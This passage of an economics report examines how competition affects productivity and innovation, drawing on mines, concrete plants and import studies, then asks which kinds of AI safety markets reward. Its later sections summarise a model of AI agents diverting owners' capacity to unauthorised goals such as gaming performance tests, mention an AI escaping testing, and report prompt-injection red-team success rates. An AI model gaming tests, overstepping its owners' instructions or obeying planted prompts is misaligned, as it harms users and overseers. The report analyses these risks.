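The decomposition has a weakness when plants close. If plant A closes and leaves plant B with 40 per cent of the market and plant C with 60 per cent, share-weighted productivity rises to 26. The simple average rises from 20 to 25, and the covariance term falls from 3 to 1. These changes come only from the closure of the worst plant, but they make it look as if the plants improved and the market became worse at giving the more productive plants a larger share. Researchers therefore need to know which plants have closed.

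American telephone equipment is the classic application. For most of the twentieth century, AT&T ran the dominant telephone network and bought nearly all of its equipment from its own subsidiary. In 1968 a regulatory decision forced it to let customers connect certain devices made by other companies. According to Works in Progress, the number of plants making telecommunications equipment grew from 164 in 1967 to 584 in 1987. At first, efficient plants had almost no advantage in market share. The figure linking the two was 0.01 in 1974, but it reached 0.28 in 1980 and 0.35 a year later. (Albrecht calls this a correlation, but it is probably the covariance term.)

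Olley and Pakes find that the industry's productivity grew faster after deregulation, even though the average plant's did not. They attribute this to capital moving to better plants, as productive ones expanded and unproductive ones shrank or closed. Albrecht emphasises that customers could now shop around. The two explanations are compatible, since a plant that wins customers has a reason to expand, but the plant data can't show why customers chose particular phones.

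Colombia's reforms in the 1990s had a similar effect across a whole economy. The government cut the average import tariff from over 62 per cent to around 15 per cent and made it much cheaper to dismiss workers. Works in Progress reports that existing factories became about 3 per cent more efficient over five years, while overall productivity grew by nearly 8 per cent. *The Effect of Structural Reforms on Productivity and Profitability Enhancing Reallocation* (Eslava, Haltiwanger and colleagues, 2004) finds that the gains associated with the reforms came from activity moving from less productive businesses to more productive ones. Import competition can't explain all of the gains, because the government changed several things at once, and cheaper dismissals would have helped weak factories to shrink even without it.

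The iron mines had less room for this kind of gain. They all worked under similar rules, so steelmakers could not switch to a much better local mine, and most of the improvement had to happen inside each mine. Buyers of telephone equipment had a wider choice because hundreds of new firms had entered the market.

### Competition between concrete plants

These cases don't show which effect is more common when competition varies without a crisis or a sweeping reform. Backus (2019), in *Why is Productivity Correlated with Competition?*, studies this question using American ready-mix concrete plants. Concrete starts to harden in the truck, so plants compete only with others nearby, and hundreds of separate markets can be compared within one country. Plants also reported their output in cubic yards. If they had reported only revenue, a plant with little competition might have looked productive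 simply because it charged more.

His data cover about 7,400 observations of plants from the censuses of 1982, 1987 and 1992. He measures competition mainly by the number of plants per square mile. But one very efficient plant may scare off rivals, which would make its market look uncompetitive. Backus therefore uses only the variation in plant density that he can predict from building permits and local spending on roads. More construction attracts more concrete plants, but should not by itself make a plant more efficient.

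Backus then has to separate improvement within plants from selection, the closure of weak ones. In his model, owners learn how productive a plant is by running it, then decide whether to keep it open. The plants in a later census are therefore those that were productive enough to stay open after the earlier one. Backus removes the estimated effect of competition from each plant's earlier productivity, estimates how strongly the remainder predicts its later productivity, and adjusts for this when he compares markets. If crowded markets were more productive only because their weak plants had closed, little difference should remain after this adjustment.

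Most of it remains. A one-standard-deviation increase in competition, which on his scale means somewhat more than twice as many plants per square mile, is associated with about 4 per cent higher productivity. Improvement within plants accounts for 3.39 percentage points of this, selection for 0.34, and the movement of sales to better plants for 0.25. The estimated selection effect is not statistically distinguishable from zero, even though about a third of the plants disappeared between censuses.

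Backus also checks the result in a way that relies less on his model. In crowded markets, the top and bottom of the productivity range were both higher, by about the same amount. If competition worked only by closing weak plants, it would raise the bottom and leave the top where it was. Selection of this kind may still contribute, but it can't explain the pattern alone.

Backus found less evidence about how plants improve. Plants in crowded markets specialised more in concrete and used more management hours per hour of production work, which suggests better management, but he found no further clues in a survey of management practices. Most of his evidence comes from comparing different places, and his estimate from following the same plants over time is too imprecise to be useful. His main model assumes that, apart from the direct effect of competition, a plant's own choices do not affect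 how its underlying productivity develops. That may be reasonable for mixing concrete, but it leaves out the deliberate research a firm might use to find a new method.

### From known methods to missing ones

In each of these industries, the knowledge needed for most of the improvement probably already existed. Machine operators in Minnesota already knew how to tighten a bolt, and the cement makers' foreign rivals were already working more efficiently. Competitive pressure gave firms a reason to use what they knew, and it moved sales and capital to firms that were already more productive. This is strong evidence that competition works when a firm has a method but does not use it, and reasonable evidence that it works when the firm can copy one.

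Schmitz's argument depends on ruling out new technology as the cause of the mines' gains, so it is not evidence that competitive pressure can produce a method nobody has. An industry gets most of the benefit of removing waste once, but can go on improving if it keeps finding new methods. The later figures from Minnesota fit a one-time gain from removing waste. Output per hour in 1995 was about 120 per cent above its 1980 level, almost exactly where it had been in 1987. Some savings were still possible, since one mine made further large gains when it changed its work rules again in 1993.

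These cases also leave open whether pressure can lead to a discovery. The mines could survive by making changes they already understood, so they had little reason to take a risk on research. In cement, competition may even have made later innovation easier. The old contracts had stopped managers from cutting jobs when they found a better production method, so managers had less reason to look for one.

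At a frontier lab, the closest equivalent to the old work rules is the neglect of a known safety procedure, such as reporting incidents promptly. Competitive pressure could correct that quickly if the lab lost money or customers because of it, as the mines did because of waste once cheaper ore was available. The mines are not a precedent for duties that still lack an accepted method.

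## What competition does to firms that lack the capability to respond

The iron mines could respond to competition from Brazilian ore by dropping rules that obviously wasted time. Many firms have nothing so easy to change. When a better rival appears, they have to learn or invent something, and competition makes this urgent while reducing the profit available to pay for it. Which effect is stronger depends a good deal on how far behind the firm is.

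### Firms that are level, ahead or behind

*Competition and Innovation* (Aghion, Bloom and colleagues, 2005) presents the best-known account, a model in which each industry has two firms that make the same product. Each innovation moves a firm's technology up one step. The firms are always either level or one step apart, because whenever a leader moves up, the laggard automatically learns to copy the leader's previous technology. A leader therefore gains nothing from more research and does none.

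Suppose each step doubles what a worker can produce, and customers spend £1 million a year on the product. A leader can set its price at the laggard's cost and take the whole market. Its costs are half its revenue, so it earns £0.5 million and the laggard earns nothing. Two level firms that collude perfectly share what a leader would earn and get £0.25 million each, but if they compete without restraint, they undercut each other until neither makes a profit. The model measures competition as the fraction of a leader's profit that a level firm fails to get, so the scale runs from 0.5 (perfect collusion) to 1 (no collusion).

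A firm decides how much research to do by comparing what it would earn after a success with what it earns now. Stronger competition lowers the profits of level firms but not of leaders, so a level firm has more to gain by getting ahead. This is the escape-competition effect. A laggard has to draw level before it can lead, and stronger competition makes drawing level less profitable. This is the discouragement effect. (The paper calls it Schumpeterian, after the economist Joseph Schumpeter, who saw temporary monopoly profits as the reward for innovation.)

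If the interest rate is zero and research at rate n costs n²/2, the two kinds of firm choose these rates:

Level firm: n₀ = √(h² + 2cπ) − h

Laggard: n₋₁ = √(h² + n₀² + 2π) − h − n₀

Here c is the strength of competition, π is a leader's profit, and h is the rate at which laggards copy their leader without doing any research. A rate of 0.5 means one success every two years on average. The table uses π = 0.5 and h = 0.25.

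| | Competition 0.5 | Competition 0.65 | Competition 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit of a level firm (£ million) | 0.25 | 0.175 | 0 |
| Extra profit from moving ahead (£ million) | 0.25 | 0.325 | 0.5 |
| Research rate of a level firm | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.78 |
| Research rate of a laggard | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.26 |
| Share of industries in which firms are level | 39% | 33% | 25% |
| Steps per industry per year | 0.785 | 0.793 | 0.772 |

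At full competition, a laggard earns nothing by drawing level, but it still does some research because it can't lead without doing so first.

The last row counts every step by either firm, including free copying, and it rises before it falls, forming the inverted U. When competition is weak, level firms have little reason to get ahead, so industries stay level for a long time. More competition then raises the total, because it mostly affects level firms and gives them more reason to get ahead. When competition is strong, one firm soon gets ahead, and most of the time the other is a discouraged laggard that has yet to catch up. In this example, the total rises by only about 1 per cent and then falls by nearly 3 per cent. With other values for π and h, it only rises or only falls.

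The laggard in this model is able to innovate but lacks a reason to. A pound spent on research gives it the same chance of success as it gives its rival, and it can also copy its rival for free. Real laggards often have worse staff and equipment too, so the model probably understates their difficulties.

### The evidence from Britain

Aghion and colleagues looked for the inverted U in data on 311 companies listed on the London Stock Exchange, covering 17 industries between 1973 and 1994. They measured innovation by patents, giving more weight to those that later patents cited. They measured competition by profit margins, since firms with strong rivals can't charge much more than their costs. Patenting peaked in industries with margins of about 5 per cent of sales. Their fitted curve implies that an industry with a 10 per cent margin would produce about 36 per cent fewer patents than one at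 the peak, and an industry with no margin about 44 per cent fewer.

A successful invention can raise a firm's margin, which would make it look as if weak competition had led to the invention. To deal with this, the study used changes in competition caused by government policy, such as the Thatcher government's privatisations and the creation of the European single market. The curve hardly changed. It also had the same shape when innovation was measured by research spending, although far fewer companies had reported their spending and the result was not statistically significant.

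A profit margin says little about who the competitors are. Aghion, Blundell and colleagues (2007), in *The Effects of Entry on Incumbent Innovation and Productivity*, studied what happened when foreign firms set up new operations in Britain. Such firms often bring better technology than the local ones have. The study measured each British industry's distance to the frontier by comparing its output per worker with that of the same industry in the United States. It then estimated an equation which, without its control variables, looks like this:

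Productivity growth = α + β₁E + β₂D + β₃(E × D)

E is foreign entry in the previous year and D is the distance to the frontier, so the effect of entry on an existing plant is β₁ + β₃D. If β₁ is positive and β₃ is negative, entry helps plants near the frontier, but the benefit shrinks with distance and eventually becomes a loss.

A study of British industry found that entry by foreign firms was associated with faster productivity growth in existing plants where the industry was close to the American productivity level. Where the industry was far behind, the link was weak or even negative. Because foreign firms choose where to build, the study used policy changes that had opened some industries and not others to help isolate the effect of entry. Plants might also have become more productive by copying the newcomers, so the study counted British firms' US patents as well and found a similar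 contrast. The explanation is that firms near the frontier can survive a strong entrant by innovating, while firms far behind have little hope of beating it however much they spend.

These results describe the firms that were already there, so they leave out any gain from market sorting.

Studies of other countries disagree about whether competition helps most near the frontier. *Competition, Innovation and Distance to Frontier* (Amable, Demmou and Ledezma, 2007) examined patents in 15 industries across 17 rich countries from 1979 to 2003 and found no sign that it does. In some estimates, stricter market regulation was associated with more patents, especially in the most advanced industries. *Do Product Market Regulations in Upstream Sectors Curb Productivity Growth?* reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, finding that rules restricting competition among suppliers slowed productivity growth,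 and did so most near the frontier. Both can be right, because the first measures patents and the second productivity, and a firm can become more productive without inventing anything. The contrast between advanced and backward industries is fairly well supported for Britain, but it isn't a general law.

### Chinese imports in Europe and the United States

China's entry into the World Trade Organization in 2001 put many Western manufacturers under pressure at about the same time. Bloom, Draca and Van Reenen (2016), in *Trade Induced Technical Change?*, followed firms in 12 European countries between 1996 and 2007. Where China's share of an industry's imports rose by 10 percentage points over five years, firms took out about 3.2 per cent more patents, and their total factor productivity rose by about 2.6 per cent. The patent estimate comes from 8,480 firms that had patented before. It fell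 to 1.9 per cent, and was only weakly significant, when the model allowed each industry its own trend.

The study's main evidence that the imports caused the change comes from textiles and clothing. Europe had limited Chinese imports of some products with quotas, which it removed in 2002 and 2005. Chinese imports of those products then grew by an average of 240 per cent. The quotas had covered 77 per cent of cotton fabrics but 2 per cent of wool fabrics, presumably because of each industry's bargaining power decades earlier. The estimated effects on technology were larger when the study relied on the end of the quotas.

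Some firms responded to competition by inventing more, but those with few patents or low productivity shrank and closed much faster than the others. Their decline accounted for about half of the overall improvement in technology, and innovation within firms contributed about as much.

In 2020, David Autor and colleagues reached a different result for the United States. They matched three decades of American patents to the companies that owned them. Companies more exposed to foreign competition lost sales, profits and jobs. These companies also produced fewer patents, once the researchers accounted for separate trends in different sectors.

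The inverted U could reconcile the two findings. If American manufacturers already faced stronger competition than European ones, the same shock could have pushed them past the peak while European firms were still approaching it. Bloom and colleagues suggest another mechanism, which may have been stronger in Europe. A firm may have engineers and machines that it can't easily use elsewhere, which they call trapped factors. When Chinese goods destroy the market for the old product, the engineers have less to do, so it costs the firm less to have them develop a new one. An American firm that could dismiss its engineers more easily would have less reason to do this. Neither explanation has settled the dispute.

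The findings may also conflict less than they seem to. Campbell and Mau (2020), in *On "Trade Induced Technical Change"*, found several coding errors in an important check on the European patent results, and the corrected check no longer showed a statistically significant effect. According to a summary of this work in FREE Policy Briefs, Chinese competition is unlikely to have led to a significant increase in European innovation, though more research is needed. Given this criticism, the European study is weak evidence that competitive pressure makes firms invent.

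Even the original result would not show that pressure helps firms catch up with a better rival. European manufacturers had a large technological lead over China, but Chinese firms could make similar goods more cheaply. The Europeans could escape this competition by moving to products that Chinese firms could not yet make. Imports from other rich countries, whose firms were at least as advanced technologically, had no significant effect on the European manufacturers' innovation.

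### Why a firm may fail to learn from its rival

Absorptive capacity is a firm's ability to recognise, take in and use knowledge that someone else has produced. The management scholars Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal, who introduced the idea in 1989 and 1990, argued that it depends largely on what the firm already knows. A firm with no chemists, for example, may not notice that a rival's patent matters, let alone see from it what to try next. Research therefore helps a firm understand other people's discoveries as well as make its own. A firm that has neglected research for years can't quickly buy this understanding when a rival appears, because it doesn't know what to buy or whom to hire.

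General Motors had plenty of engineers and money but took decades to learn from Toyota, whose advantage lay mostly in how it organised work. Baily and Gersbach (1995), in *Efficiency in Manufacturing and the Need for Global Competition*, report that in 1990 Toyota was around 40 per cent more productive than any other carmaker in Japan. No patent stopped competitors from adopting its system, and Toyota could reproduce it in factories abroad, but other companies never fully matched it. The system had grown through many small improvements, a lot of them suggested by workers. Workers made suggestions only because the company assured them that they would not lose their jobs if they found a better way of working.

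American carmakers first tried to close the gap by automating several factories much more heavily, but this did not bring the gains they wanted. In 1984 GM and Toyota reopened a closed GM factory in Fremont, California, as a joint venture under Toyota's management. Many of the old workers returned, and the factory soon performed far better than it had under GM. GM's managers could study Toyota's methods there firsthand, but the company was slow to repeat the result elsewhere.

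In 2014, the economists Susan Helper and Rebecca Henderson explained GM's difficulty in adapting to competition by relational contracts, which are understandings too vague to write down or enforce in court. They hold only because both sides expect to keep working together. For example, a worker who stops the production line to report a fault has to trust that the supervisor wants to hear about it. GM could quickly copy the cord that stops the line, but it had spent years teaching its workers not to trust their supervisors. Competition gave GM a very strong reason to change, but the company still went bankrupt in 2009. Pension and health care costs also contributed, although Helper and Henderson think the usual accounts overstate their role.

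In an experiment published in 2013, Nicholas Bloom, who also worked on the import study, and a different group of colleagues tested the effect of teaching textile firms near Mumbai the methods they lacked. They gave randomly chosen plants several months of free advice from a management consultancy and gave the others only a short diagnosis. The consultants taught routine practices such as recording defects, maintaining machines before they broke and keeping track of stock. Productivity rose by 17 per cent in the first year.

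The firms had competitors before the consultants came but had not adopted these practices. The researchers concluded that the main obstacle was a lack of information. Owners had not heard of some practices and doubted that others would be profitable. Competition had also failed to remove the badly managed firms, because the well-managed ones could grow only as far as their owners' time allowed. The experiment covered only 17 firms, but the random selection makes it better evidence of cause than most comparisons between industries. The consulting worked because the consultants already knew the method and how to teach it.

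### Which rivals a firm must face

A firm may also fail to learn because none of its competitors does anything better. Baily and Gersbach compared nine industries in Germany, Japan and the United States in 1990, using data and experts from the consultancy McKinsey. They argue that a firm has to compete against the best producers in the world, and that strong domestic competition isn't enough. German carmakers competed hard within Europe in the 1980s but competed less directly with Japanese producers than American carmakers did, and by 1990 they had done little to raise their productivity. By then, the best factories of the three big American carmakers had caught up with all but the best Japanese ones.

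Breweries show how little it can help to have the knowledge nearby. German companies made much of the advanced machinery that American and Japanese breweries used, but most German breweries were small, competed only with their neighbours and kept their older equipment. Their output per hour was 44 per cent of the American level. (Some of the difference reflects German drinkers' preference for local beer.)

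To test the argument more widely, the study measured how exposed each of the 18 trailing industries was to the world leader through imports, exports and foreign-owned factories. On a scale from 0 to 100, American carmaking scored 73, German carmaking 49 and German steel 2. The more exposed industries were generally closer to the leader in productivity.

Frank Lichtenberg, an economist who commented on the paper, pointed out that selection could partly explain this. Children in a national football championship play better than those in a local league mainly because only good players reach the championship. Baily and Gersbach reply that in most of their cases the leaders had entered the laggards' markets, so the laggards did not have to become productive before facing them. This is a reasonable answer, but with only one year of data they couldn't follow what happened after the leaders arrived.

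Another commentator, F. M. Scherer, doubted that the competition has to be global. He cited a study of American industries between 1972 and 1987 in which rising imports had no significant effect on productivity growth by themselves and helped only where a few large firms dominated the market, presumably because those firms had more waste to remove. He also noted that American industries reacted very differently to the import shocks of the late 1970s and early 1980s. Car and steel makers eventually improved, while television and video recorder makers cut their research and in effect left the lead to Japan. All of them faced world-class rivals, so exposure alone can't explain the difference.

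### Does competition work only on capable firms?

Firms under competitive pressure have acquired methods they lacked, so the strict claim that competition improves only firms that already have the method is false.

Some firms bought the technology they lacked. American companies built small steelworks called minimills, which were more productive than the older mills, and got much of the equipment from Germany. Other firms copied their competitors. Ford designed its Taurus to be easy to manufacture after Japanese companies had shown how much labour this saved. Foreign companies also brought in methods that were new to the country but that they already used at home. In seven of the nine industries Baily and Gersbach studied, foreign-owned factories using local workers were about as productive as their owners' factories at home that made similar products.

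Eastern Europe after communism offers a broader test, because many companies there had never had to find a customer. *Competition, Innovation and Growth in Transition* (Aghion, Carlin and Schaffer, 2002) used a survey of more than 3,000 firms in 25 countries and found that competitive pressure improved the performance of both old state enterprises and new firms. The effect was stronger in firms that could not expect the state to rescue them, which fits the condition that failure must have a credible consequence. However, many new firms lacked finance, which competitive pressure could not supply. An earlier study of the same survey found that firms with one to three competitors grew 10–12 per cent faster than firms with none or with more than three. Most of what these firms introduced was new to their market but already familiar elsewhere.

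A looser version of the claim is that competition works only if somebody already has the method and the firm can get it. This fits most of the evidence, including the failures. The Mumbai firms, for instance, lacked access to known practices until someone taught them. But Japanese manufacturing is a serious exception. In 1960 most of the Japanese industries in the study were well behind the Americans. The carmakers caught up partly by copying, but they also developed ways of designing products and organising work that nobody else had, and they overtook the Americans they had learned from.

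It is hard to say how much competition contributed to this. The Japanese companies had to compete with the world's best firms in export markets, but Scherer points out that tariffs, cartels and limits on foreign investment protected many of them at home. They also licensed foreign technology, and rapid growth made it easier to promise workers that improvements would not cost jobs. Some parts of the new system had existed in American factories for decades. Above all, a carmaker could try a small change and count the cars and faults within a week. That made the search much easier than one in which nobody can tell whether a change has worked.

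The claim therefore holds only in a much weaker form, that competition can succeed if a method for meeting the requirement exists or if research could plausibly find one. This condition rules out very little. Even when it is met, competition may fail because a firm is too far behind to see any profit in trying, or because it cannot use what it finds.

GM and the Mumbai mills lacked methods that others already had. A frontier lab that lags in protection against misuse can likewise copy others' methods or hire people who know them, but all the labs may lack a way to show that a highly capable model will follow its instructions. The labs are fairly evenly matched in model capability. The 2005 economic model predicts the most innovation among evenly matched firms, but only in whatever wins customers.

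## Which kinds of AI safety the market rewards

Some kinds of safety help AI labs win customers. A business that uses an AI model to answer customer questions will look for another supplier if the answers are often wrong. It has far less reason to leave over the risk that the same model could help a stranger attack a hospital's computers. Competition therefore gives labs a strong motive to fix failures that hurt their customers, but little motive to fix those that mainly hurt other people.

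### Failures that customers notice

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) sorts accidents by who suffers and by how large and rare they are. The table applies this division to AI, mostly using Trout's examples.

| | Small and frequent | Large and rare |
|---|---|---|
| Harm to customers | Wrong answers, leaked data, an agent that an outsider has hijacked | A coding agent's mistake shuts down a company's main systems |
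| Harm to other people | A model reproduces someone else's copyrighted text | A model escapes during testing and commits serious crimes on other computers |

A customer who suffers the harm can take its business elsewhere, but the victims of external harm can't.

Customers must also be able to tell a safer product from a riskier one. Economists distinguish experience goods, whose quality buyers discover by using them, from credence goods, whose quality they discover much later or never. A programmer soon notices code that doesn't run, but a model's safety in untested situations is a credence good. Trout's review of the economic literature finds that the less buyers can observe a product's safety, the further firms' precautions tend to fall below the level best for society. Reputation can partly make up for this, but less so as competition increases.

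*The Minimum Safety Standard, Consumers' Information, and Competition* (Marette, 2007) models a market with two firms, each of which can pay to make its products more likely to be safe. If buyers can recognise safe products, they pay more for them, which covers the cost of a minimum safety standard and lets both firms stay in business. If buyers can't, the standard that is best for society usually leaves only one firm, because it takes a monopoly's profits to pay for safety that buyers can't see. If safety is very expensive, even the standard fails and buyers stop buying. The model is simple, but it identifies a real difficulty, which is that the competition that should push firms to meet a safety requirement may remove the profit that would pay for it.

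### A model of the market for safer chatbots

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) works out how much a profit-seeking AI industry would spend on safety. In the paper's model, one lab supplies a language model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. If the chatbot gives someone unqualified legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency's reputation suffers. The lab doesn't bear this harm, because it doesn't fully control how the agency trains and uses the language model.

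The lab and the agencies make their decisions in this order:

1. The lab decides how much safety training to give the model.
2. Each agency bargains with the lab over the fee for using it.
3. Each agency decides how much further safety training to pay for.
4. The agencies compete for customers by choosing how much to sell.

Everyone looks ahead, so the lab's spending on safety depends on the fees it expects to get for a safer model. An agency's cost of serving a customer is:

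c = a + b/n^β

Here a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, and n is the amount of safety training. The model starts at n = 1, where the safety-related cost is b, and β (beta) measures how quickly further training reduces that cost. If β is 0.5, for example, four times as much training halves the safety-related cost. The formula comes from scaling laws, which describe how an AI model's errors fall as its training data grow. Training by the lab reduces the cost less than the same amount of training by the agency, whose own data are more relevant to its work.

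Competition makes the agencies spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profits. An agency with a safer chatbot has lower costs and takes customers from its rivals, and it doesn't count their lost profits against its own gain. If five agencies offer close substitutes (0.8 on the model's scale from 0 to 1) and β is 0.5, Tsoy's formulas imply that each agency wants about 2.4 times as much safety training as would be best for the industry's profits.

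However, more competitors can also reduce safety. With more agencies, each has fewer customers over whom to spread the cost of training. In the same example, going from two agencies to five reduces the training each one wants by about a quarter.

The lab may spend too little on safety training. The training makes every agency's chatbot safer, but the lab pays for it first and earns only what it can later get by bargaining with the agencies. If the lab charges a flat subscription and has the same bargaining power as the agencies, it receives half of the gain and pays the whole cost. The agencies would often be better off if they jointly paid the lab for more safety, but each bargains alone.

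A minimum standard can correct some of this. A standard for the agencies raises the amount of safety training if it is stricter than what they would choose on their own. A standard for the lab's own model never reduces the total, even though the agencies respond by doing less. If either standard is too strict, the agencies may stop using the model or the lab may leave the market. These results assume perfect enforcement, with audits that work and fines large enough to matter. Such enforcement is plausible for a chatbot's bad legal advice, but not yet for the duties that lack an accepted method.

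Tsoy explicitly leaves out catastrophic risks and considers only less serious errors that scaling laws can describe. The main model also has only one lab, so the competition is between that lab's customers. The model gives good theoretical support for the idea that competition between businesses can make them pay for safer chatbots, but it can't show that competition between frontier labs would do the same.

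### When extra effort achieves little

In Tsoy's formula, more training always helps, so a firm can meet any standard if it spends enough. How much is enough depends on β. The following simplification is this report's own. A firm chooses n, its spending on safety, to make the sum of its remaining loss and its spending as small as possible:

b/n^β + n

The developer should keep spending until one more unit of spending would reduce the loss by only one unit, which happens when n = (βb)^(1/(1+β)). The table shows the result for two problems, one where effort works fairly well (β = 0.5) and one where it hardly works (β = 0.05).

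| | β = 0.5 | β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Spending when b = 100 | 13.6 | 4.6 |
| Remaining loss | 27 | 93 |
| Spending when b = 1,000 | 63 | 42 |
| Remaining loss | 126 | 830 |

When b is 100, the firm facing the harder problem spends a third as much as the other and still bears 93 per cent of the original loss. It stops there because any further spending would cost more than it saved. If strong demand from customers makes the failure ten times as expensive, the firm spends nine times as much, but 83 per cent of the loss remains. To halve its loss, it would need about a million times as much training, compared with four times as much when β is 0.5.

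Demand might still matter, because it can make a new technique more valuable. With the same numbers, the harder problem costs the firm 97 in spending and remaining loss, and the easier one costs 41. The firm would therefore pay up to about 57 for a discovery that raised β from 0.05 to 0.5, and much more if demand were ten times stronger. However, a research project with a one-in-twenty chance of success would be worth less than 3, and less again if rivals could copy the result. Demand also doesn't help a firm work out where to look for a new technique. Tsoy's model leaves out this search, because it takes β as given and describes firms that buy more of a technique they already have.

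### How prices could restrain a misdirected AI agent

*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) studies a more troubling failure than bad advice from a chatbot, in which AI agents use their owners' resources for something the owners did not ask for. Pinter is an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, but the paper gives his own views.

Each firm in the model has a fixed amount of AI capacity, which an AI agent divides between useful work and an unauthorised task, such as getting a high score in a performance test without writing the software the owner wanted. The agent picks the split that maximises the firm's expected profit plus the agent's own score on the unauthorised task. Each extra unit of capacity diverted to that task adds less to the agent's score than the one before.

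Suppose all the agents divert more. Software engineers now have less useful AI to work with, so firms want to hire fewer of them at the old wage. The number of engineers is fixed, so wages fall until firms are willing to hire them all. With useful AI scarcer and labour cheaper, an extra unit of useful AI work is more profitable. Each agent maximises profit among other things, so it then has less reason to divert. These price changes limit diversion even if no owner can control the agents.

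Pinter then adds a shared risk. The more capacity the agents divert in total, the more likely it is that a disaster destroys much of the economy's output. A disaster would reduce profits but not the agents' scores, so as the risk grows, profit matters less in their choice and diversion becomes more attractive, which raises the risk further. This feedback can partly or wholly cancel the restraint that prices provide.

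In one of his numerical examples, where a disaster would destroy 99 per cent of output, the economy can settle in either of two states. In the better one, agents divert about 3 per cent of capacity, which by his formula gives a roughly 14 per cent chance of disaster. In the worse one, they divert about 87 per cent and disaster is almost certain. The technology and the agents' goals are the same in both states, which differ only because the agents expect different amounts of diversion from one another.

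No firm has a reason to prevent this, because each is too small to affect the common risk. In the basic model, firms can therefore buy more AI capacity than is good for society. They can also pay to verify what their agents do, but if they all do, wages rise and useful AI work becomes less profitable, which undoes some of the benefit. Moving money from capacity to verification can work better, provided firms do it together.

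The numbers in the example are illustrative. Pinter asked frontier language models for more plausible ones, and their central answers implied a single outcome with little diversion. He treats this result as exploratory. It also seems a poor basis for judging whether AI models are trustworthy, because it relies on estimates from AI models.

A more basic limit is that prices can restrain an agent only if it gives some weight to profit. They might discourage such an agent from wasting time on a test score, but they would not restrain one whose goals had no connection with the business. The model also assumes that owners know what their agents maximise, but labs have no accepted way to establish this for their most capable AI systems.

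### Turning external harm into a private cost

Courts can make firms pay for the harm they do to outsiders, which gives firms a reason to prevent it. In Tsoy's model, firms spend more on safety when the fine for accidents is larger. Trout argues that liability matters most when the victims are outsiders, because the market already punishes some of the harm that firms do to their own customers.

However, a firm can't pay more than it has. Suppose a lab has assets of $50 billion, and each year its model has a one-in-1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $1 billion a year, but the lab's expected payment is only $50 million, so it has no financial reason to spend more than that on preventing the accident. Lawyers call such a firm judgment-proof. Its owners would also lose their future profits if it went bankrupt, which can make them more careful. But if they are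 more afraid of going bankrupt from poor sales than from an accident, they may take even less care.

Insurance can replace a distant loss with a regular premium. An insurer that covered the full trillion would have to charge at least $1 billion a year, and could charge less if the lab reduced the risk. The law would have to require the lab to buy this cover, because the lab gains little by insuring against damages it could never pay. Insurers can also inspect their customers, set conditions or refuse to cover them. In the United States, car insurers jointly fund an institute that publishes crash ratings and develops safety technology. But an insured firm has less to lose from an accident, and so less reason to prevent one, which economists call moral hazard. Insurance makes a firm safer only if the insurer's pressure outweighs this effect, and Trout collects examples of both outcomes.

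To reward safety, an insurer has to know which precautions reduce the risk. Car insurers can learn this from a great many crashes, but AI has no comparable record of catastrophes, and labs change their models every few months. An insurer can check whether a lab keeps its computers secure. But if nobody can tell a trustworthy model from one that only seems trustworthy, the insurer has to charge the same for both, and a lab gets no discount for making its model more trustworthy.

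Insurers typically exclude catastrophes from their policies, and few could pay for a trillion-dollar one. Governments have stepped in to cover nuclear accidents and terrorism, but the American programmes charge essentially flat rates, so being safer does little to lower a firm's premiums. Governments also struggle to promise credibly that they won't rescue an important industry or compensate its victims after a disaster, which weakens the threat of liability.

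Trout recommends compulsory insurance only for catastrophic risks, provided by one specialised insurer, ideally owned jointly by the major labs. He works for a company that insures AI, so he has an interest in the idea, though he says the company did not fund the research. The best argument for his proposal may be that such an insurer could fund safety research for the whole industry. The insurer would benefit from a discovery whichever lab used it, while a single lab would bear the cost of the research and share much of the benefit with its rivals. This would be a better way to fund the search for a method, but labs would still have to wait until one was found.

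### Progress against hijacking and misuse

Prompt injection is a useful test of how far customer demand can push firms on a safety problem with no known complete solution. Attackers can plant instructions in the emails, web pages and documents that AI agents read, and an agent that follows them may leak its user's data or take actions the user never wanted. The victim is often the customer, so labs have a strong commercial reason to prevent these attacks. Even so, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that the problem may never be fully solved.

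In late 2025 the security firm Gray Swan tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, a single strong attack succeeded 4.7 per cent of the time. The rate rose to 33.6 per cent with ten attempts and 63 per cent with 100. Some rival models had rates as high as 92 per cent.

Claude models then came close to the limit of what an older benchmark could measure. Anthropic replaced it with one that it had developed with Gray Swan and the British and American governments' AI testing bodies, according to the Japanese site TechFeed. The new benchmark has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reproduces Anthropic's results, which show how often an attacker succeeded at least once in 15 attempts:

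| Model | Developer | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | Meta | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 20.8% |

The rate fell by nearly two thirds from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5. The drop since Opus 4.5 looks larger, but the tests differ too much to compare directly.

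The setting also makes a big difference. VentureBeat, a technology news site, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When it worked through a graphical interface, attackers succeeded 57.1 per cent of the time within 200 attempts, even with safeguards. For Opus 4.8 in a web browser, the reported rate was about 31 per cent before safeguards. Opus 5 had no failures in 129 browser scenarios, though that result may include safeguards.

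This is progress on an unsolved problem, and further evidence against the strict claim that competition improves only firms that already have the method. But a success rate of 2 per cent is not negligible, since an attacker who made 15 attempts against each of 1,000 similar agents could expect to hijack about 20 of them. No attack succeeded in the 129 browser tests, but so few tests cannot rule out a weakness in about 2 per cent of such scenarios. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes an earlier success rate of 1 per cent as meaningful risk rather than a solved problem. It also describes FIDES, a different approach from Microsoft that controls how information can flow through an agent system and is meant to block these attacks by design.

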